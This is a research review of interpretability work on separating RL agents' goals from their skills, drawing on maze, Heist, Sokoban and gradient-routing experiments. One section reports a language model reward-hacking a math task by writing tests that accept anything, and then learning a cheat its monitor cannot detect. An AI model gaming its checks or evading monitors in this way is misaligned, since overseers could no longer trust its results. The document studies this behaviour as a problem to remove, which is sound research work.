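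The CoinRun edits support the claim that a skill can be separated by edit, because the agent loses much of its ability to detect one kind of object but keeps its other abilities. They only partly support the claim that a skill can be separated by location, because at least half of the effect of seeing buzzsaws remained after the edit, even though nearly all of the edited feature was in one channel.

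Sternberg's test of separate modifiability requires two edits, one that changes the drive but not the skill and one that does the reverse. Removal studies usually lack the second kind. The buzzsaw edit resembles it, because it damages a skill but leaves the agent's drive to reach the end of the level. But it cannot be paired with the cheese vector to complete the test, because the two edits were made to different agents and the cheese vector probably damages recognition as well as the drive.

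Even the word "blind" is an interpretation, since an agent that saw buzzsaws but had stopped avoiding them would fail in the same way. The value output, which estimates the chance of success, could help distinguish the two cases. If the estimate still fell when a buzzsaw came near, but the agent ran straight into the buzzsaw, the network would have kept some recognition and lost the avoidance. Hilton and colleagues made their edit before the network divides into policy and value, so both outputs lose the same information. The edits to the maze network also come before it divides into policy and value.

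### Belief or motive in channel 55

A reader asked Mini and colleagues why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation" rather than as its belief about where the cheese is. Channel 55 changes when someone moves the cheese. The reader argued that the mouse's model of the cheese's location should change too, while its motive to seek cheese would presumably stay the same.

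Grietzer replied that the channels seem to have different roles. Channels 42 and 88, for example, each seem to start a computation that encourages the agent to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. He therefore thought of each channel as a perceptual gate to its own cheese-pursuing computation. The retargeting experiments give this view some support, since channel 88 had much the same effect as channel 55 but channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze. This shows that the later layers use the channels differently, but not that the channels are motives, because several pursuing computations could all depend on beliefs about where the cheese is.

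Turner replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is should count as part of changing its motivation. He used "cheese-seeking motivation" to mean, roughly, a part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a region of the maze, which moves with the cheese if there is any. Channel 55 belongs to such a part. He added that any motivation has to reduce to simple operations that are not motivational in themselves, so someone who looks at one of them can always wonder where the motivation really is. He expected this to feel strange the first few times.

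The reader agreed that motivation must reduce to simple operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, it is hard to know which false belief would lead it to, for example, put the red balls in the blue basket. Other parts of the agent might allow that kind of control, and the reader would reserve the word "values" for those. Turner agreed that editing beliefs has limits, and said he was more interested in how training builds motivations than in controlling advanced AI by retargeting it.

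Turner's definition is a version of the constitutive account. It is a reasonable use of the word "motivation", but it does not help someone who wants to remove the mouse's motive and keep its ability to recognize cheese. If the channels that record the cheese's position are part of the motivation, then damaging the mouse's ability to detect cheese also damages its motivation, and the two cannot be fully separated.

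The reader's description fits the experiments better. The resampling test shows that the 11 channels matter mainly because they encode where the cheese is, and the cheese vector works only at particular places. Neither result identifies a representation of how much the mouse wants cheese. Such a representation could be in the weights that turn the cheese's position into movement toward it, which none of these edits changed.

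The disagreement is hard to settle in the maze because the mouse can show that it knows where the cheese is only by going to it. Setting an activation in channel 55 to 5.5 could give the mouse a false belief that cheese is at the corresponding location or a new desire to go there, and it would take the same path either way.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looks later in the network, at channel 121, whose activations indicate the direction of the cheese. In mazes like those used in training, the cheese is almost certainly above the mouse when the channel's activations total more than 30, but this signal is less reliable in other mazes. If the mouse's moves depend on this signal, some of its apparent indifference to cheese in unfamiliar mazes could be a failure of skill, which a stronger drive to reach cheese would not fix.

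A better test needs an agent that sometimes sees an object before it has a reason to approach it. The agent in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order. A channel that records where the red key is while the agent is still going for the blue one would be closer to a belief, and a channel that becomes active only when the red key is next would be closer to a motive.

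## A maze agent with several goals in the same channels

In the game Heist, an agent goes after different objects at different times, so an experimenter can compare its activations when the target is a key with its activations when the target is something else. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarises a University of Cape Town master's thesis, supervised by Jonathan Shock, that made this comparison. The agent seems to use the same channels for every target, at different levels of activation. The researchers did not find a channel in the middle of the network that becomes active only when the red key is the next target.

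### Keys, locks and a small network

In the game Heist, the gem is in a maze behind up to three coloured locks. The agent has to collect the blue key, then the green and then the red, because each lock blocks the way to the next. According to *EnvGen* (2024), a paper on training agents in game levels written by language models, the agent scores only by stealing the gem. So during training, a key was useful only for reaching the gem.

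The trained agent collects keys even when they are useless. In a maze with no locks, where it could walk straight to the gem, it goes to the blue key first about 93 per cent of the time. An agent that planned the quickest route to its reward would skip the keys, so this one seems to have acquired a drive to reach them. It may have a separate drive for each object or a single drive to reach the objects in a fixed order.

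The network has five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the cheese-seeking mouse's network. The convolutional layers feed into fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The researchers chose a small network to have fewer layers to analyse. They trained it for about 800 million steps with PPO, a policy-gradient method. It mastered the game only when they gave it an unlimited supply of new mazes instead of the usual few hundred fixed ones.

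### Swapping the object at the end of a corridor

In the first main experiment, the agent walked through a T-shaped maze with an object at the end of one arm. At each step the researchers made four versions of the picture, identical except that the object was a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem. They ran the network on all four and averaged each channel's activations over the whole maze.

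The same channels responded in all four cases, and their average activations rose and fell together, but at different levels. Suppose a channel averages −5, −3 and −4 over three steps with the blue key in the maze, and −3, −1 and −2 with the green key. The two series have a correlation of exactly 1, because they always differ by 2 and correlation ignores a constant gap. In the real network, the correlations between objects averaged 0.956 in the layer conv3a and 0.931 in a later layer, conv4a. The researchers conclude that the level of activation, rather than the choice of channel, encodes the target.

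The high correlations are not very surprising by themselves, because the four pictures differ in only one small object and most of what the network computes should be the same. The consistent gap between the curves is better evidence for a code, but the code could represent what the agent sees rather than its goal, since the only object in the maze is both.

To test whether a channel's activation level affects the agent's choice, the researchers put all four objects at the ends of different corridors and set one channel to a chosen value at one location. Different ranges of values in the same channel sent the agent to different objects, but most of the values that worked were well above the 99.9th percentile of the channel's normal activations. The researchers therefore treat this result as evidence about the structure of the weights, not about how the network normally picks a target.

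A channel can also carry a mixture of signals that another method could separate. One such method is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a larger number of features, with a penalty for having many active at once. If the agent had a "blue key" signal spread over many channels, the autoencoder might collect it into one feature.

The researchers trained five autoencoders on each of the two layers, with four times as many features as the layer had channels. When they put the reconstructed activations back into the network, the agent kept 99.6 per cent of its performance for conv4a and 102 per cent for conv3a, so the reconstructions had lost almost nothing the agent needed. But the autoencoders did not learn a separate feature for each target. A single feature could still send the agent to several objects, depending on the feature's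 value, just as a single channel could. This makes a hidden blue-key signal less likely but doesn't rule it out, because an autoencoder can also reconstruct a layer accurately by more or less copying its channels, including any mixture of signals in them.

### Adding the same number everywhere

If the level of activation marks the target, raising or lowering the level should change where the agent goes. The researchers tested this in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with one object in each of the four arms. They added a single number, the offset, to every activation in a layer.

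| Layer | Offset | Object | How often the agent collected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None edited | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| conv4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| conv2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| conv2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |
| conv1a | Best value found | Gem | 50% |

An offset of 4.8 in conv4a made an agent that nearly always took the blue key nearly always take the green one instead. The researchers had tried many other steering methods, including vectors towards or away from a particular object, like those Mini and colleagues used on the mouse, but found them much less effective. At the extreme offsets, the agent more often failed to collect anything, but it usually still reached an object. The cross-shaped maze has only one junction, so this is a fairly easy test of navigation.

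Surprisingly, adding the same offset everywhere works, so the later layers must respond to the level of the activation as well as to where it is lowest. Suppose the activation is −10 near the blue key and −7 near the green one. Adding 4.8 everywhere gives −5.2 and −2.2, which leaves the area around the blue key lower by 3, as before. If the later layers only sent the agent to the place with the most negative value, the offset would change nothing.

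The researchers think the activation level tracks how far the game has progressed. In the channels that vary most, the average activation jumps each time the agent collects an object. In channel 18 of conv4a, it rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over one game. Adding a positive number would then make the activations resemble those of a later stage, when the agent already has the blue key and should be heading for the green one. The offset of 4.8 is about 40 per cent of the rise in channel 18, so its size is at least plausible.

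This explanation fits the switch from blue to green but not the other results. As positive offsets in conv4a increase, the agent should switch to the red key and then to the gem. Instead, it went to the red key when the researchers subtracted from the activations, and no offset in that layer made it take the gem more than about 3 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the code may wrap around at its lower end, but say they are uncertain. They also suggest that red is harder to reach because the agent never had reason in training to take the red key before the other two. They could not predict which offsets would lead to which object, so they had to try a range of values.

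If the explanation in terms of stages is right, the agent leaves the blue key alone because it acts as if it had already collected it, and the offset has not removed its drive to reach that key. Keeping the offset in place after the agent collects the green key would help to test this. The agent should go on to the red key if it acts as if it has the blue one, but go back for the blue key if it merely prefers green to blue.

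### Where the agent still has to go

The activations in conv4a also form a spatial pattern that the averages don't show. Strongly negative activations follow the corridors of the maze and mark areas that the agent still needs to visit. When the agent collects an object, the activations around that object go to nearly zero. The researchers call this spatial gating, and describe the negative values as suppressing future targets until the agent should pursue them.

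The test was to set the activations to zero in three of the four arms of the cross. The maze itself stayed the same, so the agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the unedited arm in every trial. In one example, the agent normally goes to the blue key, but after the edit it goes to the green key in the unedited arm. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, so this result is better evidence about how the network works than the edits with extreme values.

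The agent stayed away from the edited arms after their negative values were set to zero. This is hard to reconcile with the word "suppressing", because removing the suppression of a target should have drawn the agent into those arms. A simpler explanation is that a negative value marks a place as still to be visited and a value near zero marks it as finished or empty.

The researchers then shuffled the objects among the arms, and the agent avoided an edited arm whichever object was in it. They removed channels from the edit one at a time and found that editing a set of 13 of the 32 channels was enough to keep the agent out of an edited region every time. Leaving out one of the 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25 per cent.

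This edit therefore steers the agent away from particular places rather than kinds of object. To stop the agent from pursuing blue keys, someone would have to find the blue key in each new maze, and the edit would also keep the agent away from anything else nearby. The edit may not affect the agent's goals. A channel that responds to visible objects and the corridors leading to them would also go to zero when an object is collected, because the object disappears from the picture. An agent that avoids an edited arm may not detect anything in it, much as the mouse probably failed to detect the cheese.

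### Target in earlier layers, direction in later ones

The researchers also trained linear probes, which predict a fact from a weighted sum of a layer's activations. One set was trained to predict which object was the current target, and the other to predict which direction the agent should move.

| Probe for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
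| Target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The researchers interpret this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the target and the fully connected layers (fc1 to fc3) turn it into a movement. This interpretation would fit the component account.

The division is less sharp than that, at least for direction. The direction probe scored slightly higher on conv3a than on fc1, and only 3.7 points below its best score, which was on fc2. Accuracy for the target's identity also fell gradually and was still fairly high at fc2. Both probes were at chance on fc3, even though the agent's choice of move depends on that layer and the agent moves competently, so a low score does not show that a layer lacks the information.

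A probe on the whole of the first layer, conv1a, could not identify the target, but the researchers found individual channels there that detect particular objects with over 90 per cent accuracy: five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. The whole-layer probe had access to those channels too, so its failure probably comes from how it learns or combines the signals. These channels are the closest thing in the network to separate parts for separate objects, but they come so early that they more likely belong to the skill of recognising an object than to a drive to reach it.

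High probe scores can also mislead. *Searching for Goals* describes probes on an agent that plays the survival game Craftax. The probes were good at predicting which intermediate goal would be useful next, but so were baseline probes given only the agent's observations and inventory. In many situations the picture makes it obvious what to do next, so anything that encodes the picture well also encodes the goal. Steering the agent with the probes' vectors did not make it pursue other goals. The same could apply to Heist, where the objects left in the maze show which one comes next. The offset and zeroing experiments therefore matter more than the probes, because they changed what the agent did.

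### A target that can change but not be deleted

The Heist agent can still find its way when an offset changes its target. This counts against the version of the constitutive account in which each drive contains its own route-finder. Deleting a drive would do the most damage under that version. If the agent had four self-contained drives, raising every activation in a layer by the same amount would probably not switch it from one drive to another.

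But there is no obvious part to delete. Suppose, to simplify, that a level of −12 sends the agent to the blue key, −8 to the green and −4 to the red. Setting the channels to zero would disrupt the pursuit of all three keys, since they share the same channels. Adding 4 would redirect the agent from blue to green, but also from green to red. Removing only the drive for the blue key would require changing how the later layers respond to levels near −12. In principle, an edit could do this by turning −12 into −8 and leaving the other levels alone. The drive would then be separable even though it has no location of its own. The experiments did not include such an edit.

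Even a perfect edit would be hard to recognise in the ordinary game. An agent that no longer pursued the blue key would head for a green key that it could not reach, because the blue lock is in the way. It would never get the gem, so its score would look like that of an agent that had lost the ability to navigate. The maze without locks is a fairer test of the edit.

The difference between drives may be more compact in the Craftax agent. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports that small sets of weights determine which rewards that agent pursues. The researchers found these weights by retraining the agent while allowing only a few weights to change. They conclude that the agent has reflexes that can be partly redirected to a new goal, but no long-term reasoning that can be. The method finds weights that are sufficient to give the agent a different goal, but these may not be the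 weights that stored the old one.

The Cape Town researchers suggest that networks with several goals may represent them differently from networks with one, since Mini and colleagues found channels in the mouse's network that track the cheese's location. But the two networks also differ in other ways. The Heist network has a third as many convolutional layers, and it learned a different game from a different supply of mazes. The researchers studied only one game and one small network, and they warn that a larger network might solve the same game differently.

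Most of their results also come from one point in training. They saved 60 copies of the network along the way and found spatial gating in other copies too, but the roles of individual channels changed during training. The list of 13 channels might therefore be wrong for the same agent after a little more training, and anyone who used such a list to define an edit would have to recheck it whenever the agent learned something new.

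## A Sokoban agent that plans from boxes and targets

The experiments on the maze mouse and the Heist agent found activations that influence where each agent goes, but they did not show how either network works out a route. Researchers have worked out much of how an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban finds its routes. This makes it easier to ask where the agent's goal enters its planning, and whether someone could change the goal there.

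In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The agent trains on levels with four boxes and four targets. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and it loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

The network follows a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel holds one value for every square of the grid. The network runs its layers three times before each move and carries their values to the next move, so it has a memory, which the mouse's network lacks. Unlike PlaNet and MuZero, it has no planner written by its designers, so if it plans, it must have learned to do so from reward.

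### Thinking time and readable plans

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of this kind and then made it wait for six steps at the start of each level while it kept receiving the same picture. The share of medium-difficulty levels it solved rose from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent. The agent also delays on its own, sometimes walking in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. Making it wait six steps first eliminated about three quarters of these early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, it often stood still instead of circling.

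They trained linear probes on the network's activations to find out what it computes in that time. One probe predicts, for each square, whether the agent will push a box off it and in which direction. It predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps in advance, and its predictions improved as the network had more time.

The researchers then edited the activations to change the direction this probe predicted. The agent pushed the box in the new direction in 49.3 per cent of cases. The success rate rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. The second measure is fairer because the agent tends to resist pushes that would ruin the level, but it also allows three attempts per case.

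### Forcing a longer route

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied another network of the same design. They trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions formed chains that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met. Several chains could grow at once.

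The drawings are individual examples, but the agent's behaviour also suggests a search that takes time. In one set of levels, a box and a target lie at the far end of a corridor, and the agent can immediately push another box onto a target at the entrance, which blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, two extra steps when it was 10 and three when it was 14. Longer corridors should need more time if a plan has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

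Bush and colleagues also built levels in which the agent or a box could take either a short or a long route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the activations for the short route, and a direction vector to those for the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random vectors of similar size.

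| Layer edited | Agent takes long path | Same, random vectors | Box takes long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors did better in every layer, though their advantage was much smaller for boxes in the first layer. These edits change the route but not the goal, since the boxes still have to end up on targets. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they stopped forcing a bad plan on their agent, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Erasing a plan would therefore be a poor way to delete the drive, because the network would make a new plan from the picture.

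### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the 2024 network's plan from individual channels, without a probe. They call 59 of the 96 channels path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, strong activation at a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent.

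A plan starts with filters that detect boxes, targets and the agent in the picture and activate path channels on a few squares near each. Near a box, these are squares along the channel's direction. Near a target, they are squares from which a push in that direction would bring a box closer to the target.

The network then extends the plan using convolutional filters, like those in the mouse's network, that Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels. In a "box right" channel, the forward kernel passes activation one square to the right, where the box would be after the push. The backward kernel passes it one square to the left, where the box must have been before. These weights encode how a push changes a box's position, so the researchers describe them as part of a learned transition model. Other kernels pass activation between channels for different directions, so a plan can change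 direction. Their weights are smaller, so plans tend to go straight until something blocks them.

Walls produce negative values in the path channels. When a path hits a wall, the same kernels pass these values back along it, pruning the path by weakening it until another can replace it. In one level, the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across cases drawn from 512 levels, this edit prevented pruning in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels, which store moves more than about ten steps ahead, but in only 48.9 per cent in the short-term channels. Negative values have other uses in the short-term channels, such as suppressing competing directions so that one dominates at each square.

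Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. Their explanation is still incomplete. For instance, it does not cover how the agent switches between boxes or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses.

### A corridor example

A simplified corridor with invented numbers shows how the steps fit together. Number its squares from left to right, with the agent on square 1, a box on square 2 and a target on square 7. The agent has to push the box right from squares 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The "box right" channel starts with a value of 1 at square 2, because of the box, and at square 6, because of the target. On each pass, the kernels add the old values of a square's two neighbours to its own:

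new(x) = old(x) + old(x − 1) + old(x + 1)

Values cannot rise above 1 or fall below −2. The agent's square and the target receive a stop signal, a negative value that cancels whatever the kernels pass to them. Both squares therefore stay at 0, and the plan cannot spread past either end.

| | 1 (agent) | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
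| After one pass | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After two passes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two ends meet after two passes. Now suppose a wall on square 5 holds the value there at −2. Square 4 becomes negative on the first pass, square 3 on the third and square 2 on the fifth. The plan to push right is then gone, so it no longer competes with a plan to push the box down from square 2, if there is room to do so.

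### Where the drive might be

Deleting the activation that starts a plan at the target changes little in the corridor, although this activation looks like a good candidate for the drive because it marks where a box should go. The forward kernel still extends the plan from the box, and the stop signal at square 7 still ends it at the target, so the network reaches the same plan after four passes instead of two. If the stop signal at the target were deleted too, the plan could run past square 7, and the agent would push the box over the target. Moving the starting signal to square 4 and the stop signal to square 5 would instead produce a plan that leaves the box on square 5, which is ordinary floor.

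None of the three studies reports removing or moving the target's signals in the real network while leaving the extension kernels unchanged, so it is not known whether the agent would plan equally well for another square. Taufeeque and colleagues hope that further research will identify what goal such a network has.

The closest attempt to change the target was in the 2024 study, where Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict the agent's next target and edited the activations to change the probe's prediction. The agent acted on the changed prediction in at most 13.2 per cent of cases. The probe may have picked up a correlate of the target that the network does not use. Even if the probe did pick up information the network uses, the network would still have received the original target positions from the picture.

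The same problem limits what the channel ablation shows. Eight of the 37 channels outside the plan mostly mark targets, and some of these also mark boxes or the agent. Erasing their stored values did not remove the network's information about the target, because the network could detect the target again in the next picture. In their notes, the researchers describe one of the eight as very important because ablating it made a difference in 18 of 20 levels. But that channel also responds to boxes and to squares the agent will visit, so the difference could reflect a loss of skill.

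Bush and colleagues removed the agent from Sokoban levels and found that the network still formed plans linking boxes to targets, although some of these plans later disappeared. They infer that the network searches for feasible routes between boxes and targets. This supports the idea that the boxes and targets trigger planning, but it does not show that the target's contribution can be edited on its own.

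An experiment on route length gives some support to the constitutive account. Taufeeque and colleagues placed two partly finished paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The agent took the longer path. When they left three squares to complete on the longer path and two on the shorter, it took the shorter one. The network's usual preference for short routes therefore seems to arise because short plans finish first. Although training penalised every step, there may be no separately stored preference for short routes to delete. Removing the preference would require changing how plans grow, which is the planning skill itself.

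Taufeeque and colleagues also compare the path channels to a value function, because targets raise their activations, obstacles lower them, and the network selects the strongest path. On this view, the same activations encode both where a route goes and how good it is, so erasing the path channels would remove both the plan and its evaluation. But the target's signals come from outside these channels, so the part of the drive that specifies the destination might still be separable.

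A good test would have to avoid blinding the agent to targets, as the cheese vector probably blinded the mouse to cheese. One could remove the target's contribution to the path channels but leave its contribution to the channels that mark targets. If the marking channels still tracked the targets while the agent ignored them, the network would have kept at least some of its ability to recognize targets. But the marking channels also send stop signals to the path channels, so the edit would have to cut those connections too.

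### Whether the kernels are a general skill

The extension kernels work on larger levels than those used in training. The original network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 squares because its plans faded over long distances. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update its memory by 1.2, and it then solved levels of up to 25 × 25. They used a probe to choose the moves because the network's output layer accepts only 10 × 10 grids. This edit extended the skill's reach without changing the goal, but Sternberg's test would also require an edit that changed the goal without affecting the skill.

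Training also gave the network targets in many positions, so the kernels could plausibly plan a route to an ordinary floor square, much as the mouse could be sent to places without cheese. A different kind of goal, such as a drive to keep boxes apart, would be harder. The kernels learned only to connect boxes to targets, and half of their search works backwards from a known destination, which a drive to keep boxes apart doesn't provide. Bush and colleagues consider the learned algorithm specific to its domain, because Sokoban has obvious places to search from at both ends.

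The Sokoban network uses separate extension kernels for walking and for pushing. Those in the channels for the agent's movements find paths to the boxes. The network therefore learned similar skills separately, although the component account predicts that drives will share skills because sharing is efficient. An experimenter could test how reusable the pushing kernels are by freezing them and retraining the rest of the network to push boxes to a new kind of place, such as squares beside a wall. If the kernels implement a general skill, the network should learn this much faster than one with random kernels frozen in the same position.

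## Networks trained to keep things apart, and the cost of removal when they are not

Training determined where the mouse, the Heist agent and the Sokoban agent stored what they learned, so researchers had to search for it afterward. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) choose the location before training, so anyone who later wants to remove something knows which weights to delete. Their method can separate two goals, but separating a goal from the skills it uses is harder.

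### Deciding which weights learn from what

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask that depends on the example. In simplified form, the update of weight i after example z is

Δθᵢ = −α · mᵢ(z) · ∂L(z)/∂θᵢ

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's output was, and α is the step size. The mask mᵢ(z) is usually 1 or 0. To store Spanish in one region of a language model, for example, one would give every Spanish text a mask of 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. All the weights still help to compute the output, because the mask affects only what they learn from it. Cloud and colleagues apply their masks to the activations of a few layers rather than directly to the weights, which also blocks any learning that would have to pass back through those activations.

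The masks leave the reward unchanged. This helps when trainers cannot always see what an agent did, because an agent that loses reward only for the misbehaviour they notice may learn to misbehave where they do not look.

### The DIAMOND and GHOST agent

Cloud and colleagues tested the method on an agent that moves around a 5 × 5 grid. Two squares in random positions are called DIAMOND and GHOST, and an episode ends when the agent reaches either one or after 32 steps. The trainers want the agent to go to DIAMOND, but they can find out which square it reached, and label the episode, only if that square is flagged. Each square is flagged with probability p, and the agent can see the flags.

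The network contains two small networks of the same design, called experts, and a gate that outputs a number g between 0 and 1. For a state s, it combines the outputs of the DIAMOND expert D and the GHOST expert G as

g · D(s) + (1 − g) · G(s)

and a final layer turns the result into a score for each move. The agent earns 1 for reaching either square. When a labelled episode ends at GHOST, the mask lets G learn from it but not D, and the trainers push the gate towards 0. When one ends at DIAMOND, only D learns and they push the gate towards 1. Unlabelled episodes update both experts and the gate in the ordinary way. After training, Cloud and colleagues fix g at 1, which removes the GHOST expert.

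For comparison, one agent was trained to lose a point for reaching a flagged GHOST and gain one for reaching any other target. It learned to walk to GHOST whenever GHOST was unflagged and nearer than DIAMOND. Another agent trained only on episodes whose outcome was known. The agent with its GHOST expert removed outperformed both with p as low as 1 per cent. At 5 per cent, it did about as well as the others with six times as much labelling. The masks and the gate were both necessary. Without the masks, the experts did not reliably specialise. With the gate fixed at one half, they specialised early in training but on average lost the difference later.

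The edited agent almost never heads for GHOST alone, but it walks onto GHOST when that square lies on the shortest path to DIAMOND. Cloud and colleagues consider this a shortcoming, because it lowers the agent's return by about 0.2 compared with an agent whose trainers could see every outcome. The result is encouraging for someone who wants to delete a drive, because the agent treats GHOST like an ordinary square rather than avoiding it.

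### Two goals, or a goal and a skill

The architecture suggests that the GHOST expert contained navigation skills as well as a drive. Each expert takes in the whole grid and processes it through two layers of 256 units before the gate combines their outputs. The experts share only the final layer, which turns 256 numbers into scores for the moves. Neither expert has access to the other's computations for locating a square and finding its direction, so each probably learned its own way to do both. Duplicating these skills takes little capacity on such a small grid, where finding a route mostly means comparing two positions.

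Deleting the GHOST expert therefore probably deletes both a drive and its own copies of the skills. The experiment shows that one pursuit can be stored in a different part of the network from another, but it does not show that a drive can be separated from the skills it uses. In Millidge's terms, the experts resemble loosely coupled subnetworks.

Labelling more episodes would not solve this problem. Every episode that ends at GHOST involves both pursuing GHOST and finding the way there, so a mask chosen by episode puts both in the same part of the network. To store the route-finding skill elsewhere, the agent would need a shared part of the network that also learned this skill from episodes with other targets.

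In an appendix, Cloud and colleagues similarly distinguish capabilities from dispositions. A capability is processing that a behaviour requires, such as detecting a red tile and computing the shortest path to it. A disposition is any other processing that determines the behaviour, such as a module that receives the paths to a red and a blue tile and picks the red one. They speculate that dispositions are easy to gather in one place but hard to delete safely, because the remaining modules must then act in situations the deleted module used to handle. Capabilities pose the opposite problem, since useful and harmful behaviour may need the same ones.

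### A tendency added to a frozen model

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, come closer to separating a disposition from skills. They freeze the weights of a language model that already has most of the relevant skills. They then add two sets of neurons throughout the model, one to keep and one to delete, and train only these new neurons.

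In their main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model has to combine given integers into an expression that equals a target number. The model returns a solution and a program that tests it, and it earns full reward if the solution passes. It can cheat by returning a test that accepts anything, by removing the rule that it must use each integer once, or by substituting an easier problem. An automatic monitor detects only the first of these. Flagged answers update only the neurons to be deleted, and all other answers update both those neurons and the ones to be kept. The researchers also train the neurons they want to keep on separate programming problems where this kind of cheating is impossible, with the other neurons switched off.

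Before the deletion, up to 38 per cent of the model's answers contained a test that accepts anything. Afterwards the model hardly cheated in any way, and its solve rate on a version of the task that does not allow cheating was about 16 percentage points higher than the original model's. When the researchers instead penalised the answers that the monitor flagged, the model learned a cheat that the monitor could not detect, removing the rule about integers in about 26 per cent of its answers. Adding the neurons and deleting half of them without routing left a cheating rate of about 22 per cent.

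The frozen model already cheated in 4.7 per cent of its answers, so at least some of the ability to cheat lay outside the deleted neurons. The deletion probably removed mostly the stronger tendency to cheat. Openly asking the edited model to write a test that accepts anything would show whether it can still do so. The method can remove only a tendency that the model acquires after the researchers add the neurons, because a drive it had already learned would be in the frozen weights.

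### Absorption

Ward and colleagues' monitor never flagged two of the three kinds of cheating, and the gridworld trainers labelled very few episodes. Deletion still worked. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled examples first builds useful features in the chosen region. Those features then reduce the error on related unlabelled examples, so the rest of the network has less error to learn from.

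An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A network's output is r + s, where r comes from the chosen region and s from the rest, and the correct output is 10. Labelled examples change only r and raise it to 8, with s still at 0. If both parts then learn equally from an unlabelled example to correct the remaining error of 2, r rises to 9 and s to 1, so deleting r leaves an output of 1. If the region had learned nothing beforehand, r and s would each have risen to 5, and deleting r would leave half of the behaviour.

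Absorption also extends to related concepts. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model to predict the word "California" through a single number in its activations. That number also became associated with Oregon, Sacramento and other American places, although the masks applied only to "California". Adding a large negative value to the number made the model write about California.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version of the method that masks the changes to the weights themselves. They trained models on English and Spanish stories, with some of the Spanish unlabelled, and found that the unlabelled Spanish mainly changed the weights they had set aside for Spanish. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is far smaller than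 the one Ward and colleagues used.

### Why deleting the region can hurt the rest

The mechanism behind absorption can also cause deletion to harm unrelated outputs. Suppose the chosen region contributes 3 to the output for an unrelated example whose correct output is 10. If only the rest of the network learns from this example, it learns to contribute the other 7. Deleting the region then reduces the output from 10 to 7, even though the network stored nothing about this example in the region.

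Cloud and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of virology from a language model by deleting chosen neurons. The deletion raised the loss on virology texts by about 1.7 and the loss on general text even more, by about 1.9. The removal became selective only after further training. They trained the model briefly on general text and then on two virology texts, to see how easily the knowledge came back. Afterward, the loss on general text was 0.03 above its original level, while the loss on virology was still 0.18 above. The general ability recovered so quickly that the deletion had probably disrupted it rather than erased it.

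In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) call this dependence co-adaptation. They tried to confine memorised stories to certain neurons by letting only repeated stories change those neurons and only unrepeated stories change the others. The model learned more slowly than an ordinary one because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the memorisation neurons also harmed its predictions of new stories, and the harm grew with training.

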